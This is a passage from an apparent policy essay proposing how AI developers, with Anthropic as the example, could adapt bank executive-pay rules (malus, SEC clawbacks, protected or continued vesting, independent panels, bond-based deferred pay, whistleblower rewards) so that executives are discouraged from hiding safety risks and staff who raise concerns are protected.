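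The British definition of a material risk-taker includes heads of risk management. An AI developer that copied it would also make its head of safety subject to malus, even though she is one of the people best placed to object to a launch. A chief executive could then threaten to cut her deferred pay for disloyalty. Limiting malus to executives therefore works only if the grounds for using it are also narrow.

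### What the SEC rule requires of Anthropic

Anthropic's shares trade on Nasdaq, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026), so the company must follow the SEC's clawback rule for executives' pay. A company owned by Anthropic's founders holds just over half of the general shareholder vote, which makes Anthropic a "controlled company". Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from some governance rules, including the requirement for an independent pay committee, but not from the clawback rule.

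Lawyers at Baker Botts set out the rule's requirements in a guide for Governance Intelligence. For Anthropic, the main ones are:

- It must have a written recovery policy, follow it, and file it with its annual report. Nasdaq cannot list a company without one, and must delist a company that does not comply.
- It must recover excess incentive pay after small accounting errors as well as large ones, if leaving the small errors alone would distort the current year's accounts.
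- It cannot compensate executives for what they have to return.
- Its board can waive recovery only in narrow cases, such as when recovery would cost more than the sum at stake.

The rule covers only pay that executives received while the company was listed. Its three-year look-back runs back from the date the board concluded, or should have concluded, that it had to correct the accounts. According to the Federal Register's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022), this gives companies less reason to delay investigating an error.

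Because only accounting errors trigger the rule, an executive who reached a revenue target by releasing a model without the promised tests would keep her whole bonus. But the rule is a minimum, so a developer can add safety failures to its own recovery policy. Sharma argues that boards should set clear consequences for executives who override a safeguard without authority. He also wants companies to record who overrode a safeguard, and why, before the release goes ahead. He doesn't propose malus, but such a record would make it much easier to apply fairly.

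### Linking executives' pay to safety

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, earned $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*). Stock whose vesting depends only on continued employment rewards safety only through the share price, which may not reflect harm to outsiders. A board could instead make some of the stock depend on safety work. Microsoft similarly announced in 2024 that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on the company's progress in computer security.

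The measure used to set executives' deferred pay could discourage staff from raising safety concerns. If an executive lost $100,000 for every serious incident that staff reported, a tester who reported three would cost her $300,000. A safer measure would be whether the developer ran the tests it had promised and dealt with the problems that staff reported.

A board should also look at bonuses that aren't tied to safety. Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, the board should ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including the effect on pay. If the delay would make an executive miss a revenue target and lose a $2 million bonus, she has a financial reason to launch on time. The board could promise to adjust her target for any safety pause, which wouldn't give anyone a new power to take pay away.

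Outsiders may soon find it harder to see how developers pay their executives. Listed companies in the US generally have to disclose the pay of at least five executives. On 13 November 2026 the SEC proposed limiting this requirement to the chief executive and the finance chief, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) describes the aim as lowering companies' costs while keeping information that matters to investors. At an AI developer, the change could hide the pay terms of a president or chief scientist who helps decide on releases. Companies must still follow the existing rules for their 2027 statements.

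### Five possible designs

A developer, legislature or group of investors could adapt bank pay rules in several ways. In the table, "inference" marks a design extrapolated from bank rules or research on bank pay, not taken from a published proposal for AI developers.

| Design | Who it covers | What triggers it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malus for executives | Those who can approve a release or dismiss staff | A finding that they hid a risk or retaliated | Inference |
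| Ban on speech-related forfeiture | All current and former staff | Any loss of equity because of safety speech | Published proposals |
| Continued or accelerated vesting | Staff who report in good faith | Dismissal within a year of the report | Partly a published proposal |
| Independent decisions on forfeiture | Anyone whose equity the company wants to take | A request by the company | Inference |
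| Deferred pay outside company shares | Executives and some safety staff | Part of each year's pay goes into the asset | Inference |

### Malus for executives who hide risks or retaliate

A narrow clause would list the conduct for which an executive could lose her deferred pay, such as hiding a test result from the board, a regulator or an evaluator, releasing a model without the approvals her company's framework requires, or punishing someone who raised a concern. "Misconduct", "disloyalty" and "harm to reputation" would not be grounds. The company would also have to hold back some of her vested equity for several years.

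If executives could lose deferred pay for hiding safety problems, they might avoid learning about them, for example by making sure nobody sends them bad test results. Under British guidance, banks should consider cutting the pay of people who should have known about misconduct, and an AI developer could do the same with its executives.

A chief executive could also use the clause against a rival. If the head of safety discussed a worrying result with an evaluator before telling the board, he could accuse her of concealing it. The clause should therefore exempt anyone who took the information to a regulator, a director or an authorised evaluator. Someone other than the chief executive would have to decide whether she had broken the rules.

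The threat of malus, which reduces or cancels deferred pay before it is paid out, may do little to deter founders. Amodei's pay for 2025 equalled about 6% of the $280 million in shares that each Anthropic co-founder reportedly sold in the listing. Malus on annual pay would matter more to hired executives, who have less wealth from other shares.

Punishing concealment could encourage reports if staff already think reporting is normal. Zhou (2017) describes a laboratory experiment in which, when norms supporting internal reporting were stronger, penalties increased it more than rewards did. A penalty for executives is therefore more promising at a company where people speak freely than at one where they are afraid to.

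### A ban on forfeiture for safety speech

A ban would stop a company from cancelling an employee's equity, delaying its delivery or blocking its sale because she raised a safety concern. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter asked for much of this when it called on companies not to hinder "any vested economic benefit". Gitau and colleagues want the law to ban contracts that discourage protected reports.

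The rules would also protect people who refuse an order they reasonably believe would break the law. An engineer might refuse to release a model that had not undergone a legally required test, but never file a report. Unless the ban covered refusals, the company could punish her and truthfully say that she had not reported anything.

A company could get around the ban by claiming that it was punishing something other than speech. For example, it might say that it was cancelling a researcher's equity because she had shared confidential files, not because she had criticised a launch. The law could require the company to prove that it would have taken equity from anyone else who shared similar files.

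Employees could abuse the ban too. Someone who sold a model's design to a competitor might claim to have been warning the public. The ban could exclude disclosures of secrets that weren't needed to explain the danger. A tester could then disclose that a model had helped with a cyberattack, without publishing the instructions it gave.

A ban lowers c in the cost formula but not p, the added chance of dismissal, so most employees would still risk losing unvested equity if they were dismissed.

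### Vesting that continues after a report

If a company dismissed an employee soon after she reported a concern in good faith, it could let her shares keep vesting for a time. Gitau and colleagues suggest accelerated vesting for employees who prove retaliation, which would give them all their remaining shares at once. Making accelerated vesting automatic, so that employees would not have to win a lawsuit first, goes beyond that suggestion.

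In the table below, the senior colleague's $2 million of unvested equity would vest evenly over 30 months. She thinks there is a 75% chance the company would accept that she made her report in good faith. Continued vesting lasts 12 months and covers up to $0.8 million.

| Terms | Unvested equity (pU) | Vested equity (cV) | Fall in value (dH) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original contract | $0.40 million | $1.50 million | $0.05 million | $1.95 million |
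| Ban on speech-related forfeiture | $0.40 million | 0 | $0.05 million | $0.45 million |
| Ban and 12 months of continued vesting | $0.28 million | 0 | $0.05 million | $0.33 million |
| Ban and full accelerated vesting | $0.10 million | 0 | $0.05 million | $0.15 million |

If a company had never put an employee's vested equity at risk, the ban would save her nothing, and she would gain more from continued vesting.

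An employee who expected to be fired for poor work might report a minor concern to keep her shares vesting. The company could limit this by covering only reports made before it warned her about her work. It could also stop the vesting once a new employer replaced her equity. Full acceleration is more tempting to abuse, because a new employee could collect four years of pay for a few months of work. Continued vesting for a year is a better default, with acceleration for people who prove retaliation.

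The employer could also decide that a report it disliked had not been made in good faith. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act largely avoids this problem because its test is whether the employee reasonably believed what she reported. A contract could use the same test, so that the company could not deny her the shares because it disliked her motives.

### An independent decision-maker

Large British banks give pay decisions to directors with no executive role. An AI developer could go further and let an outside panel decide whether the company may cancel or reclaim anyone's equity. The panel could also hear claims that a dismissal was retaliation, and order the company to keep vesting the employee's shares until the panel decides.

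Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a possible candidate for the panel. The company's registration statement describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", and the trust can generally choose a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. He also thinks founders and employees together can overrule it, which would be a larger problem because the panel might have to rule against a founder.

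Outsiders would also struggle to enforce the trust agreement. Sharma notes that outside shareholders can sue to do so only if they have held at least 10% of a defined group of votes for a year. An employee with a few thousand shares would fall far short of that threshold, so she would need her own contractual right to have the panel hear her case.

The company could influence a panel by choosing its members, paying them and deciding which records they see. Staff could choose some members, and all members could serve fixed terms with pay set in advance. The panel would also need the right to see how the company had treated other people who broke the same rule.

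Even an imperfect panel could greatly reduce the risk of losing vested equity. If the company would try to take the senior colleague's vested equity in half of cases, and the panel wrongly agreed in one-fifth of those, her chance of losing it would fall from 50% to 10%, and her expected loss of vested equity from $1.5 million to $0.3 million. A panel that took two years to decide would help less, especially if the company could block her from selling shares while she waited.

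### Deferred pay outside the company's shares

A developer could put part of each executive's pay into government bonds or a broad investment fund and release it after four years. Shares tie an executive's pay to investors' opinion of the company, and investors may be happy with a risky launch. Bonds would also hold their value after an accident that ruined the company, so malus would still be a meaningful penalty. If the executive with $10 million of unvested shares had held bonds instead, the developer could cancel the full $10 million even after a 95% fall in the share price.

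In 2014, William Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, proposed using senior bankers' deferred pay to help cover any large fine on their bank. This would give them a reason to stop misconduct early. At an AI developer, a shared pool like that could turn colleagues against anyone whose report led to a fine. An individual account, which the company could cut only for its owner's own conduct, would avoid this.

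The company might also spend the deferred pay or lose it in a bankruptcy. To prevent this, it would need to keep the assets in a separate trust that its creditors could not touch, and give the trustees clear instructions about when to pay. The trust would also stop managers from delaying payment to an executive they had fallen out with.

Some safety staff might want this option too, because a fall in the share price after their report would cost them less. The effect is small, though. If all $2 million of the senior colleague's unvested equity were in bonds, a 1% fall in the share price would cost her $30,000 instead of $50,000. She would still lose the $2 million if the company dismissed her. Recruits might also refuse bonds after seeing others get rich from shares, so a developer would probably have to offer a mixture of both.

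### Rewards for whistleblowers

A reward compensates an employee for the expected cost of speaking up. The SEC's rewards are a share of the penalties it collects, but many AI safety failures would not lead to large penalties. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. If California paid the SEC's top rate of 30% on the largest fine, the person who reported the violation would receive $300,000. An employee who thought she had a 10% chance of getting that reward would value it at $30,000, far less than an expected cost of $450,000. To cover that cost at the same odds, the reward would have to be $4.5 million.

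Very large whistleblower rewards may reduce reporting. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a model of this effect built by Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng. In the model, a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell an employee, who could then fix it or report it to a regulator. With moderate rewards, the manager tells her, and she usually fixes the defect and sometimes reports it. With very large rewards, he doesn't tell her because he expects her to report it.

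In a hypothetical example, a defect would cost the company $10 million if nobody fixes it, nothing if the employee fixes it, and $40 million if she reports it.

| Reward | Chance she reports if told | Expected cost of telling her | Cost of not telling her | What the manager does | Chance of a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | $4 million | $10 million | Tells her | 10% |
| $10 million | 40% | $16 million | $10 million | Stays quiet | 0% |

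The larger reward makes the employee four times as willing to report, but she never learns about the defect, so nobody fixes it. Zheng compares this to Theranos, a blood-testing company whose founder restricted information about its faulty devices. The comparison illustrates how secrecy can make harm worse, but it is not evidence that rewards cause secrecy. The model is theoretical and has not yet been tested against data.

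Bank pay rules may fit AI developers less well in one respect, because safety testers often discover problems before their managers do. A manager cannot hide a result from the person who produced it, but he can decide not to commission the test. *Whistleblowing and Information System Design* models a similar choice, in which a manager would set up a perfectly informative system for early warning of defects if nobody could blow the whistle, but may prefer a less accurate one when whistleblowing is possible. Legal requirements for testing, and evaluators with their own access to models, would make it harder for managers to avoid finding problems.

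The same concern applies to accelerated vesting, which Gitau and colleagues compare to the SEC's reward programme. Anthropic's employees held an average of $16.1 million in unvested RSUs, valued at the offering price. If any good-faith report could release that much, managers would have a strong reason to limit what staff could see. They would have less reason to do so if vesting accelerated only when retaliation was proven.

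A modest payment that does not depend on a fine would create less of this problem. The AI Whistleblower Initiative already offers defence grants and helps AI staff find specialised lawyers, often for free. A fund could also pay living costs for a year or two after a dismissal. Someone who spends $150,000 a year would need $300,000 for two years. That would not replace millions of dollars in lost shares, but it could let her contest her dismissal without having to settle quickly.
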